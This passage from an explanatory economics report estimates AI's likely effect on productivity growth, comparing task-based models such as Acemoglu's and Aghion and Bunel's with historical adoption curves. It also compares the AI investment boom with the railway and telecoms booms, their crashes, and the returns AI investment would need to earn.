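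A technology that never pays off would produce the same dip in productivity that the J-curve predicts. We therefore can't tell from weak productivity figures whether a technology will eventually succeed, and anyone who cites the J-curve to explain them needs separate evidence that firms are doing the redesign. That evidence is mixed. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, describes many firms as still in a "wait-and-see" phase, trying AI out while they remain unsure about its costs, its reliability and the rules. These firms haven't begun the redesign, so the J-curve would still lie ahead of them.

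### Does faster adoption shorten the wait?

Bontadini and colleagues argue that AI's effect should show up sooner than that of steam or electricity, because the industry it improves is already large. The gain from making a technology more efficiently equals the industry's efficiency growth multiplied by its share of GDP. An industry that becomes 10% more efficient every year adds 0.04 percentage points to economy-wide growth if it is 0.4% of GDP, and 0.4 points if it is 4%. Steam engines reached 4% of GDP only in the 1860s, about a hundred years after their introduction. Making and delivering software is already about 4% of GDP in some economies, and all investment in knowledge, including research, design and marketing, is 10% to 15%.

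The argument is persuasive for software, since most programmers already use AI, but less so for the rest of the economy. Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge that the same investment increases a large capital stock by a smaller proportion than a small one, which partly offsets the advantage. The industries that use software also still have to change how they work.

Rapid adoption shortens only the first part of the delay, which in electrification was the time factory owners spent buying motors and waiting for power lines. In David's account, most of the delay came after the purchase, and the light use of AI at work suggests that most firms are at a similar point. AI will probably take less than thirty years to raise productivity noticeably. The number of people who have tried a chatbot is poor evidence for this, but AI's makers are improving it quickly, and some AI agents can take over a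 task without much reorganization of the work around it.

### Adding up the savings task by task

The task-based method needs no earlier technology. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, built it on Hulten's theorem, a result about how savings in one part of an economy add up. If an activity accounts for 5% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper to carry out, the economy's total factor productivity rises by about 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies this to all the tasks that AI might affect. Written out in full, the calculation has four factors:

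gain in total factor productivity over ten years = share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks where using AI pays × saving in labour costs on them × labour's share of value added in them

Aghion and Bunel kept the formula and changed three of its inputs. The last column shows how replacing each input alone changes Acemoglu's total.

| Factor | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's total with this one change |
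|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, as a share of GDP | 0.20 | 0.60 | 2.1% |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | 0.23 | 0.50 | 1.5% |
| Saving in labour costs | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of value added | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.7% |
| Total gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | |

Acemoglu's result comes from the first version of his paper. He later lowered it slightly, to 0.66% over the decade. He thinks even this may be too high, because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. When he allowed for harder tasks, where the right decision depends on context, his first estimate fell to less than 0.53%.

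The two totals differ by a factor of almost ten, and the largest part of the gap comes from exposure, which is three times as high in Aghion and Bunel's version. Acemoglu used a study of whether a language model could save significant time on each task. Aghion and Bunel used one based on the abilities each job requires, which put exposure at about 60% in the United States. They point out that this study didn't measure shares of GDP, but they assume the GDP share would be similar, which makes exposure one of the least certain inputs to their estimate.

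For the second factor, both estimates start from the same research on computer vision, software that interprets images. It found that at current costs, American firms would save money by using AI in only 23% of the vision tasks where they could use it. Acemoglu applied the 23% to the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assumed computing costs would fall by 22% a year, in line with recent experience, which raises the share to about half within ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80%.

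The third factor comes from experiments with programmers, professional writers and customer service staff. Acemoglu left out the programmers, whose 56% gain came from one narrowly defined task. Aghion and Bunel included them and also used a later figure for customer service, where the gain grew from 14% in the first month to around 25% after a few months.

Both versions treat a productivity gain as an equal saving in costs, but the saving is smaller if the gain is measured as extra output. An employee who produces 40% more per hour costs 29% less per unit of work (1 − 1/1.4). If the 40% in Aghion and Bunel's estimate means extra output rather than time saved, their total falls from 6.8% to 4.9%.

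The task method estimates total factor productivity, while the historical method estimated labour productivity, so the result has to be converted before the two can be compared. When an economy becomes more efficient, investment becomes more profitable, so firms add equipment and output per hour rises further. A common rule is to multiply by 1.5, which turns 0.68 points into about 1.0, within the range of 0.8 to 1.3 from the comparison with IT and electricity. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the task method gives anything from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year with the lowest and highest inputs that Aghion and Bunel considered plausible, a range wide enough to agree with almost any comparison.

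### Which inputs are out of date

Acemoglu's exposure figure of 20% describes what language models could do in 2023. It is now too low, because AI has since found original mathematical proofs and chosen research experiments more efficiently than human experts. The study behind the figure also produced a broader measure, which includes tasks that new software built on a language model would speed up. Companies have since built much of that software. Bontadini and colleagues note that earlier OECD work used this measure to put exposure at about 35%. Replacing 20% with 35%, and changing nothing else, raises Acemoglu's estimate of the total gain from 0.7% to 1.2%.

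The 23% is also out of date. It holds only if using AI is no cheaper in 2034 than it was when the researchers studied it, and getting the same result from a language model has become much cheaper since then.

Actual use gives a rough test of both inputs together. Acemoglu multiplied them to estimate that AI would affect 4.6% of all tasks within ten years. By the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog figures, generative AI was assisting 6.3% of American work hours. Hours and tasks are different units, and AI may not have saved time in some of those hours. Still, use passed the ten-year estimate in about two years, so the estimate was probably too low. Replacing 4.6% with 6.3% in Acemoglu's formula already gives a gain of about 1.0%, compared with his 0.7% for the whole decade.

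The savings figure is harder to update. In the experiments, people did a task with help from a chatbot or coding assistant. An agent that completes the whole task could save far more, though the time someone spends instructing it and checking its work would reduce the saving. If the saving rose to 80%, Aghion and Bunel's total would double to 13.7%. Acemoglu's would reach only 2.1%, because it counts so few tasks as affected. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so it becomes less reliable as the savings grow.

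Labour's share, by contrast, may have fallen. The official measure for American businesses fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, its lowest since records began in 1947. That measure differs from the one used for the 0.57 in the formula, but using 0.53 would reduce Aghion and Bunel's total only to 6.4%.

#### What the formula leaves out

The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. Its main example is research. It argues that productivity growth might double if more fields could make progress by using more computing, and that a formula that counts savings on existing tasks would miss all of that gain. Aghion and Bunel leave out research too, but they say so and treat their estimate as a possible lower bound. They also note that it could be too high, because a few large companies control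 the data and computing power that AI needs and might keep new competitors out.

The objection has become stronger since AI began producing research results of its own. But it doesn't provide an estimate of the gain, and a discovery made in 2027 may need years of testing and investment before it raises anyone's output. For a ten-year forecast, the task method is still useful for estimating the gains from doing today's work more cheaply.

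Some economic models try to include the rest. Cunningham lists two in which AI comes to automate most or all tasks, with annual growth of 18% and 30%. The 30% model's main author doesn't expect that growth within ten years. Comparisons with the internet don't apply to such scenarios, because the internet left people doing nearly all of the work.

### Borrowing only the speed of adoption

A forecaster can also combine the methods by estimating the size of AI's effect from tasks and taking its speed from history. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, did this at the OECD. They multiplied three things for each industry:

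- An average gain of 30% on tasks where workers use AI. They count it as a gain in total factor productivity, because finishing a task sooner frees up the computer and the office as well as the worker.
- The share of the industry's tasks that are exposed to AI, which is 50% to 80% in fields such as finance and software and about 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction.
- The share of firms that will use AI regularly in their core business. An employee who occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot doesn't count.

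For the third item, the share of firms using AI, they assumed an S-shaped curve and based its speed on electricity in the slow scenario, computers and the internet in the medium one, and mobile phones in the fast one. In the United States, this share reaches 30% by 2034 in the slow scenario and about 60% in the fast one. In these scenarios, AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over the decade. It adds 0.2 to 0.8 points in Japan and Italy, where finance and software make up less of the economy and adoption is slower.

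The American range comes partly from adoption and partly from differences in software. The slow scenario assumes the abilities of 2023 language models, while the other two add the software built on top of them. If about 5% of firms were using AI this intensively at the start, adoption rises by 25 percentage points in the slow scenario and 55 in the fast one, or 2.2 times as much. The productivity gain is more than three times as large in the fast scenario, so the better software must account for the rest.

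The OECD's highest estimate uses the adoption speed of mobile phones, even though the subtraction method made the smartphone look harmful. The two are compatible because how quickly people adopt a product is separate from how much it helps them produce. The main advantage of borrowing only the speed is that a forecaster can use a technology's well-documented diffusion curve without accepting a doubtful estimate of its effect on output.

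Forecasts based on similar adoption curves can still differ widely. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) bases its speed of AI adoption on the commercial web and cloud computing, and assumes that AI could substantially affect 40% of GDP. As Cunningham summarises it, AI raises output by only 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, and adds at most 0.2 percentage points to growth in any year. The forecast is low largely because it assumes, as Acemoglu does, that using AI is profitable in only 23% of exposed tasks. That figure is an estimate from the economics of image recognition, but it lowers two of the best-known forecasts for AI as a whole.

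Aldasoro and colleagues compared a wider set of estimates in July 2026 and found a median of around 0.5 points a year for total factor productivity. With the same multiplier of 1.5, that is about 0.75 points of labour productivity, roughly what Aghion and Bunel get by assuming that AI will match IT.

### What the data show by late 2026

Output per hour at American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, as output rose at a rate of 3.7% and hours worked rose by 0.1%. The productivity figure may be revised upward, because three weeks after it was published, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate of GDP growth for the same quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%.

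A single quarter is weak evidence of a trend, since the rate for the previous quarter was 2.1%. Productivity also rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is good growth, but slightly below the average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

Applying Aghion and Bunel's subtraction to these figures would probably overstate AI's effect. Growth has been 2.2% since late 2019, up from 1.5% in 2007–2019, and the difference of 0.7 points is almost the size of the IT wave. But the later period began three years before ChatGPT's release and includes a pandemic, so some of the increase may have other causes. The same problem affects the smartphone comparison, but there it makes the technology's effect look too small.

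Other causes could explain much of the strength in productivity. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), Matthew Martin of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics points to weak hiring and a slowly growing labour force, which hold down hours worked while output keeps rising. Spending on AI also raises output directly. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that the upward revision reflected AI infrastructure construction, software investment and consumer spending. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that such strong activity may come from a temporary boom in demand rather than a lasting rise in what the economy can produce. When demand is high, firms often get more out of their existing staff and equipment, so measured productivity can rise for a while without new technology.

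Bontadini and colleagues think AI's effect already shows in productivity statistics. Labour productivity growth rose from 0.8% a year in 2012–2017 to 2.0% in 2017–2024, and they attribute half of this increase to making and using software, including the research behind it. They start the later period in 2017 because Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, that year. Their measure covers all software, including payroll systems and video games, so software's contribution is an upper limit on AI's in those years, much as the figure for all IT was an upper limit on the internet's. They estimate that AI could in future add up to one percentage point a year to productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe.

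The data on working hours suggest a smaller effect so far. The share of hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in a little under two years. Combined with Acemoglu's figures for savings and labour's share, that rise implies about 0.2 percentage points of productivity growth a year. This is too small to detect in a series that moves by more than a percentage point from one quarter to the next.

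Aldasoro and colleagues report that countries better prepared for AI in 2023 tended to have faster labour productivity growth over the next two years. This is further, though inconclusive, evidence that AI raises productivity. The preparedness index measures things like digital infrastructure and skills, which could help productivity with or without AI. The researchers also found that between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, employment in the American industries most exposed to AI grew by about 0.8 percentage points less than in the least exposed ones. AI may have let firms do the same work with fewer people, or those industries may have hired too many people earlier.

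Evidence from inside firms is more positive, though much of it is opinions and plans. In a French survey that Aghion and Bunel cite, 72% of employers using AI said it had improved their employees' performance. Aldasoro and colleagues report that nearly 80% of firms in an analysis of recent earnings calls indicated they planned to automate more of their production. Executives have good reasons to tell investors this, whether or not the plans succeed.

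The share of companies in McKinsey's survey that reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37% even as the use of AI at work kept growing. Profit is an imperfect guide to productivity. If competing firms all become more efficient, they may have to pass the savings on to their customers, so the economy gains but their profits don't rise. The 37% also counts tiny and huge effects equally. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with AI having already raised productivity as much as the IT wave did. If 37% of companies, of average size, had produced the whole 8.3% gain by themselves, each would have had to raise its output per hour by about 22%.

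## Comparing AI investment with earlier booms

AI has not yet clearly raised productivity, but companies are already spending as though it will. Economists judge how unusual this spending is by comparing its share of GDP with that of investment in earlier booms. Using shares of GDP adjusts for inflation and economic growth since those booms.

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) compares AI investment with earlier booms in the United States. Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, published a draft in March and a revised one in September.

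| Boom | Years | Average yearly investment as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecommunications | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI, projected in March 2026 | 2025–2032 | 2.8% |
| AI, projected in September 2026 | 2025–2032 | 3.63% |

Based on the September figure, the AI boom would be 1.5 times as large as the railway boom and 4.5 times as large as the telecoms boom that built the internet's networks. But most of the AI figure is a forecast, while the railway and telecoms figures are for actual spending.

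### From one campus to a share of GDP

Van Nieuwerburgh starts with the cost of a single data-centre campus that draws 200 megawatts of power, about as much as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The building costs $2.2 billion, or $11 million per megawatt. Substations and grid connections add $0.4 billion. Chips and other computing equipment cost $5.6 billion, assuming 70% of the capacity holds AI hardware at $40 million per megawatt. The total is $8.2 billion, about two thirds of it for computing equipment.

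Five such campuses add up to a gigawatt (GW), so a gigawatt costs $41 billion. By March, developers had announced or planned about 200 GW of new American capacity for 2026–2032, which would cost $8.2 trillion. He spread this over the eight years from 2025 to 2032 and assumed that GDP would grow by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. If GDP was $30.5 trillion in 2025, the eight-year total is about $291 trillion, and $8.2 trillion is 2.8% of that.

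In September, Van Nieuwerburgh raised his projection because he counted more projects. He still put the cost at $41 billion per gigawatt. He expected developers to complete 183 GW by 2032, at a cost of about $7.5 trillion, and another 118 GW after that. His total spending for 2025–2032 is $10.3 trillion, so the remaining $2.8 trillion must be early spending on projects that open after 2032.

Developers may never build much of this capacity. In March the United States had about 50 GW of data centres in operation and 36 GW under construction, so at least 164 of the 200 GW were only planned. If developers dropped a third of those plans, they would build about 145 GW for $6 trillion, or roughly 2% of GDP, and AI investment would be a smaller share of GDP than railway investment was.

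Even well-funded plans can fall through. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 1.2 GW of power, and its backers planned to add nearly another gigawatt. Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) reports that they had drafted the documents and secured financing for the expansion before the deal collapsed. The original campus was due in March 2026 but may not have full power until mid-2027. It is already running OpenAI's models, so an analyst should probably treat the project as late and smaller than planned, not as a failure.

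### Why estimates of AI's share differ

Other economists' estimates of AI investment range upwards from 1% of GDP. They mostly agree on how much companies are spending, but their estimates differ because they count different things as AI investment.

| Estimate | Share of US GDP | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues, mid-2025 | About 1% | Data centres and IT factories in the United States, including equipment in the data centres |
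| Wachter and Wachter, 2025 | 1.2% | All capital expenditure by five hyperscalers, worldwide |
| Wachter and Wachter, 2026 forecast | 2.4% | The same |
| Wachter and Wachter, 2027 estimate | 3.4% | The same |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, average for 2025–2032 | 2.8% or 3.63% | Planned US data centres, with their equipment and power supply |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, mid-2025 | 5% | All IT investment, including software and office computers |

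The lowest estimate comes from *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a January bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). It puts AI investment at roughly the same share of GDP as the American shale oil boom of the 2010s, while the dot-com boom raised IT investment by about twice as much. Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s and Australia's mining boom were more than five times the size of the AI boom. The newsletter Apricitas, by contrast, places the AI boom far above the peaks of the broadband, electricity and highway booms.

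These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The mid-2025 figures come from a time when hyperscalers were spending about half of what they planned for 2026. The dot-com comparison also covers all IT, including office computers and payroll software, and broadband was only part of that.

#### Worldwide spending and American GDP

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total was $381 billion in 2025, or 1.2% of US GDP, and the companies' forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion, or 2.4%. The estimate of $1.09 trillion for 2027 is less certain, because no company had issued formal guidance for that year.

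The companies spend this money around the world, but it is being compared with American GDP. Their totals also include things like Amazon's warehouses. The Carnegie Endowment puts spending by the biggest American technology companies in 2026 at $670 billion and spending by companies and governments worldwide at almost $1 trillion, but neither figure is limited to spending in the United States.

Company totals can also be too low. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, note that hyperscalers increasingly lease data centres, and the owner's spending on a leased building doesn't appear in the tenant's capital expenditure. Wachter and Wachter found another $38 billion of 2025 spending, not included in their main total, by xAI and four smaller companies that own data centres.

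AI investment can also be estimated from official statistics. Epoch AI, a research group, adds up American spending on data-centre construction, networking equipment and computers. For computers, it extends the 2015–2022 trend in their share of GDP and attributes any spending above the trend to AI. This excludes foreign data centres and most ordinary office computers. The method would underestimate AI spending if companies were buying fewer office computers to pay for AI, because the trend would then overstate spending on office computers.

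#### Peaks and averages

Investment at the peak of a boom can be well above its average. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, says American railway construction averaged about 2.5% of GDP in the 1870s and 1880s, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's figure, but peaked at nearly 5% in the early 1870s. An article from Columbia Business School describes AI's projected 2.8% as larger than the railway boom at its peak. By Ahamed's figures, it is larger than the railway average but only a little over half the peak.

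Spending during the telecoms boom averaged 0.8% of GDP, and estimates of its peak vary. Wachter and Wachter put it at about 1.5%. *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments* (2026), part of the World Bank's *World Development Report*, puts capital spending by listed telecoms companies at $121 billion in 2000. US GDP was about $10.3 trillion that year, so the peak was about 1.2%. But the same text describes AI spending of about 2% of GDP in 2026 as more than double the telecoms peak, which would put the peak below 1%. The World Bank's two telecoms figures seem to come from sources with different definitions.

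#### A like-for-like comparison

A fairer comparison uses the rise in spending during each boom, because telecoms companies and hyperscalers both had large budgets beforehand. Listed telecoms companies spent $47 billion in 1995, about 0.6% of GDP, and their spending had risen by about 0.6 percentage points by 2000. Hyperscaler spending was also 0.6% of GDP in 2022, and the 2026 forecast is 1.8 points higher. If 70% of that increase takes place in the United States (the share Epoch AI uses for networking equipment), the American rise is about 1.3 points.

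By this calculation, the AI boom in 2026 is about twice as large as the telecoms boom. It is smaller than the whole dot-com boom in IT, which Ahamed describes as a rise from 3% of GDP to nearly 5%, but will roughly match it in 2027 if the estimate for that year is right. The calculation may understate AI investment because it leaves out leased buildings, or overstate it because it treats all of the increase since 2022 as AI spending.

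### What the spending adds to American output

GDP excludes the value of imported chips, so AI investment adds less to American output than the amount spent. If the owner of the $8.2 billion campus imports 80% of its computing equipment, or about $4.5 billion, the project raises American output by only $3.7 billion during construction. At the same proportions, AI investment of 3.63% of GDP would add about 1.6% of GDP in American production. The 80% figure is hypothetical, and the actual import share would fall if chipmakers moved more of their production to the United States.

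Soto and colleagues estimated AI's contribution to GDP growth from 2025 to early 2026 by adding up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then adjusting for trade. They found a meaningful contribution, but in quarters when imports rose sharply, they offset much of the investment.

The choice of period can change the result even more. In a March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh credits AI infrastructure with essentially all of America's GDP growth in the fourth quarter of 2025. Wachter and Wachter credit AI investment with about a fifth, but they measure growth over the year to that quarter. That growth was 2.2%, so AI's part is a little over 0.4 percentage points. If Van Nieuwerburgh means growth from the previous quarter, the total was much smaller, and the same spending would account for a far larger share.

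Investment in AI may also replace other investment. McKinsey Global Institute's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* reports that American data-centre investment tripled in the three years after ChatGPT's release and that technology investment more broadly grew by 50%. Yet total private productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP, because many other kinds of investment fell relative to GDP. The data-centre figure covers only the buildings and omits the most expensive part of the boom, but this doesn't affect the result for total investment.

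It is unclear whether AI caused the decline in other investment. Data centres compete with factories for electricians, grid connections and loans, but tariffs and high interest rates could have discouraged other investment anyway. Either way, AI investment can be as large as railway investment was without the whole economy investing more than usual.

### The railway crash of 1873

American railways grew from 35,000 miles of track in 1865 to 70,000 in 1872, according to Ahamed. The companies raised more than three quarters of the money by selling bonds. A company can stop paying dividends in a bad year, but it has to keep paying interest on its bonds or go bankrupt. Many lines duplicated each other or ran through areas with too few people to fill the trains. By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of the 350 railway companies were paying dividends.

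Jay Cooke, the most prominent American banker of the time, had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a railway from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. European investors had been buying many American railway bonds, but the war between France and Prussia in 1870 disrupted their markets. By the start of 1873 Cooke had raised only $14 million, and the Northern Pacific had laid less than a third of the track. He began lending the railway his depositors' money, which they could withdraw at any time.

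On September 18, 1873, New York's largest banks stopped lending to Cooke, and his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days. Within two years a third of all American railway bonds had stopped paying interest, and construction of new lines had almost ceased.

The crash set the network back by about five years. Investors returned for booms that peaked in 1881 and 1893, and both ended in busts. The railways still went on to drive American growth for half a century. People who predicted in 1870 that railways would transform the country were right, but many who bought bonds on that basis lost money.

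### The telecoms bust and the unused fibre

Telecoms companies made a similar mistake in the late 1990s, partly because they believed false claims about how fast internet traffic was growing. They raised their capital spending to $121 billion a year and ran up total debts of about $1 trillion, according to the World Bank. Twenty-three telecoms companies went bankrupt. The last was WorldCom in 2002, the biggest bankruptcy in American history at the time.

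Bandwidth prices fell because many companies had built networks along the same routes. In *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End*, Mark (2002) reported figures from the research firm TeleGeography showing that the price of capacity between major American and European cities had fallen about 70% in each of the previous three years. A circuit between New York and Los Angeles cost $1.8 million a year in early 2000 and less than $150,000 two years later.

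Internet traffic was still roughly doubling every year, so it about quadrupled in those two years. If a carrier's traffic grew that fast while its prices fell to a twelfth of their earlier level, its revenue would have fallen to a third of what it had been. An investor could therefore have relied on a correct forecast of internet demand and still been ruined.

#### Where the 2.7% comes from

People often illustrate the waste by saying that companies were using only 2.7% of the fibre they had laid. The World Bank repeats the figure, citing Dreazen's 2002 *Wall Street Journal* article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*. Dreazen attributes the figure to TeleGeography and applies it to installed fibre in the United States.

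Several similar estimates of fibre-optic use circulated, but they measured different things. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported in June 2001 that 5% of the fibre in the ground was active. Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* discusses an earlier Merrill Lynch estimate that 3% of available American capacity carried traffic. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* reports TeleGeography's estimate that 10% of fibres carried traffic and that operators had switched on only 10% of the channels in those fibres. Multiplying the two percentages implies that 1% of the potential capacity was in use.

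The consultancy TeleChoice reached almost the opposite conclusion. It studied 22 routes between large American cities with help from the network operators and found that 63% of them were at or near capacity, according to eWeek's *Study Fiber Glut Running Out Fast*. Both results could be true, because an operator could have been using most of the capacity it had equipped while nearly all of its fibre was unused. A fibre carries nothing until an operator installs lasers and other electronics at its ends, and each fibre can carry many channels on different colours of light.

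Some dark fibre was also sensible. Digging a trench costs far more than adding extra strands to the cable, so a company that expects to need more strands later will lay them at the start. The 2.7% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much money investors wasted. The collapse in prices and the bankruptcies are better evidence that companies built too much.

#### Who lost and who gained

Estimates of spending on fibre itself vary with the period and area covered. Deseret News reported that companies laid 100 million miles of it worldwide in two years for $35 billion. Mondaq's *FNUSA Publishes Report on the $70 Billion Fiber Optic Mistake* describes a 2002 analysis that put the spending at $70 billion and predicted that companies would write much of it off. One of its analysts expected a lot of the fibre to rot in the ground.

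Shares in Level 3, one of the main builders of fibre networks, lost more than 95% of their value. The company survived with $500 million from a group led by Warren Buffett and began buying weaker rivals. Dreazen also expected carriers that emerged from bankruptcy without their old debts to undercut those still repaying theirs. The original lenders and shareholders had in effect paid for networks that later owners could run cheaply. Internet companies and their customers gained from the low prices, and much of the spare fibre eventually carried video and mobile data.

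### How long the assets last

The cables and railway lines were still useful when demand arrived, even if their first owners had gone bankrupt. An unused AI chip loses value much faster, because after five years a new one can do the same work for less than a third of the original cost.

The difference in lifespan affects the comparison of GDP shares because chips lose their value sooner than railways. Suppose chips and other computing equipment last five years, buildings and power connections last 30, and each loses value evenly over its life. If companies invest the same amount every year for eight years and spend 68% of it on equipment, as in the $8.2 billion campus, about half the value of everything they bought remains at the end. With the same pattern of investment, a railway whose assets all last 30 years would keep about 87%.

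On these assumptions, investing 3.63% of GDP a year in AI for eight years leaves as much capital as investing about 1.8% a year in assets that never wear out. For railways, investing 2.4% a year is equivalent to about 2.1%. The AI boom would therefore leave less capital than the railway boom despite higher yearly spending. Companies will probably invest more towards the end of the period, which would narrow the gap because a larger share of the chips would be newer.

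The short useful life of chips could also shorten a bust. Unused fibre kept prices down for years because it didn't wear out, whereas surplus chips would soon be too outdated to compete with new ones. Investors in chips would lose their money faster, but those who survived might start ordering again sooner.

Buildings and grid connections are more like fibre, though newer chips need more power and cooling per rack, and an old building can be expensive to convert. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how Meta and its lenders divided this risk at Hyperion, a data centre of about 2 GW. Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion, repayable by 2049. The project costs around $30 billion, or $15 billion per gigawatt, so the price must exclude most of the chips.

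Meta will rent Hyperion under a series of four-year leases starting in 2029, and it can leave at the end of each one. If it does, the venture sells the building and Meta makes up any shortfall below a guaranteed price. Lenders therefore rely on Meta's ability to pay as well as on the building's value. Meta doesn't yet record the future leases or the guarantee as debt, so its accounts understate what it may owe. Across the hyperscalers, the credit-rating firm Moody's counted about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion was not on the companies' balance sheets.

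### The BIS warning of 2026

In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, warned that the AI boom might end as earlier investment booms did. Its *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) compares the AI boom with the canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway boom of the 1840s, the enthusiasm for electrification in the late 1920s and the dot-com boom. In each case, a real breakthrough attracted more capital than its profits could justify, and when investment fell, it brought on a recession.

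The BIS economists think companies may be overinvesting because each expects only a few winners to take most of the market. *The AI investment race* (2026) presents a formal model of this argument. The economists also worry about how companies are paying for the boom. Hyperscalers are borrowing because their spending has outgrown their spare cash. Some chipmakers and hyperscalers buy shares in AI laboratories that have promised to buy chips or computing power from them, so part of the sellers' revenue is their own money coming back. If AI revenue disappointed, the laboratories, data-centre builders and lenders could all get into financial trouble at the same time.

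Zhang Tao, the BIS's representative for Asia and the Pacific, said that a correction could unfold much faster than past banking crises (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*). Much of the lending comes from hedge funds and private credit funds, which regulators supervise less closely than banks.

The BIS chose only booms that ended badly, which weakens the historical part of the warning. Van Nieuwerburgh's list includes the interstate highways, where investment averaged 1.6% of GDP for 17 years without a comparable crash. However, the government paid for the highways mainly with fuel taxes and didn't need to earn a profit. Examples that ended without a crash are much harder to find among large booms in which private investors competed to build a new network.

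Aldasoro and colleagues were less alarmed in their January bulletin, describing the risks to the economy and the financial system as "moderate". But they found that GDP growth fell by more than one percentage point on average in the year after past investment booms ended. The largest fall followed the dot-com boom, even though that boom was small relative to GDP, so the modest size of the AI boom in mid-2025 offered only limited reassurance. Planned spending has also risen steeply since then.

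Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, argues that a fall in AI shares would do less damage than the housing crash of 2008. People cut their spending by about two cents for every dollar they lose on shares, and by at least twice as much for every dollar they lose on housing. A $10 trillion fall in share prices would therefore reduce consumer spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. This estimate covers only consumers. If hyperscalers also halved their investment from its 2026 level, their spending would drop by 1.2% of GDP, though much of the loss would fall on chip factories in Asia.

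Another reassurance, until recently, was that rich companies were paying for the boom out of their profits. But Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure is on course to exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, their combined operating cash flow. AI still depends less on debt than the railways did. Morgan Stanley expects borrowing to cover about 40% of the investment that hyperscalers need in 2025–2028, compared with more than three quarters for the railways.

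The best argument against the warning is that demand for AI computing is strong. The BIS itself reports shortages of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment, whereas telecoms companies in 2002 had far more fibre than they could sell. Lenders have also taken risks on future demand that have turned out well so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt tied to computing for Anthropic, and lenders arranged much of that debt before the company's revenue jumped in 2026.

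That example also supports part of the warning. The chip designer Broadcom conditionally backs much of the $35 billion borrowed for Anthropic's chips, and Google, which also supplies the chips, conditionally backs the $15.2 billion of loans for the data centres. The lenders may have been confident in Anthropic's growth, but they also had promises from two much larger companies that profit from selling to it.

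## Working out the returns the investment needs

Guarantees from Broadcom and Google protect lenders, but customers eventually have to pay for AI's chips and buildings. An analyst can estimate how much income the investment needs each year and compare it with the gain from a technology as big as the internet.

### From spending to required income

Investors in a data centre need to recover their money, plus a return, before the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. Banks use the same calculation to set equal yearly payments on a loan:

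required income per year = spending × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

- r is the yearly return that investors require.
- n is the number of years the assets last.
- Income means revenue minus running costs such as electricity and staff.

The five hyperscalers' forecasts for 2026 add up to $755 billion of capital expenditure. If investors want 10% a year and the assets last six years, that spending needs to bring in $173 billion a year for six years. In the first year, $75.5 billion of this is the return, and the other $98 billion (approximately) pays back part of the original cost. If the assets last only four years, the required income rises to $238 billion a year.

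These figures cover one year's spending. If the companies spend $755 billion every year, by the sixth year they will have six years' worth of equipment in use. Each year's purchases need to earn $173 billion a year, so the total is about $1.04 trillion a year.

If the equipment lasts four years, the total is slightly lower, at $953 billion, because the companies have less money tied up at any one time. But they would have to earn almost as much with a third less equipment.

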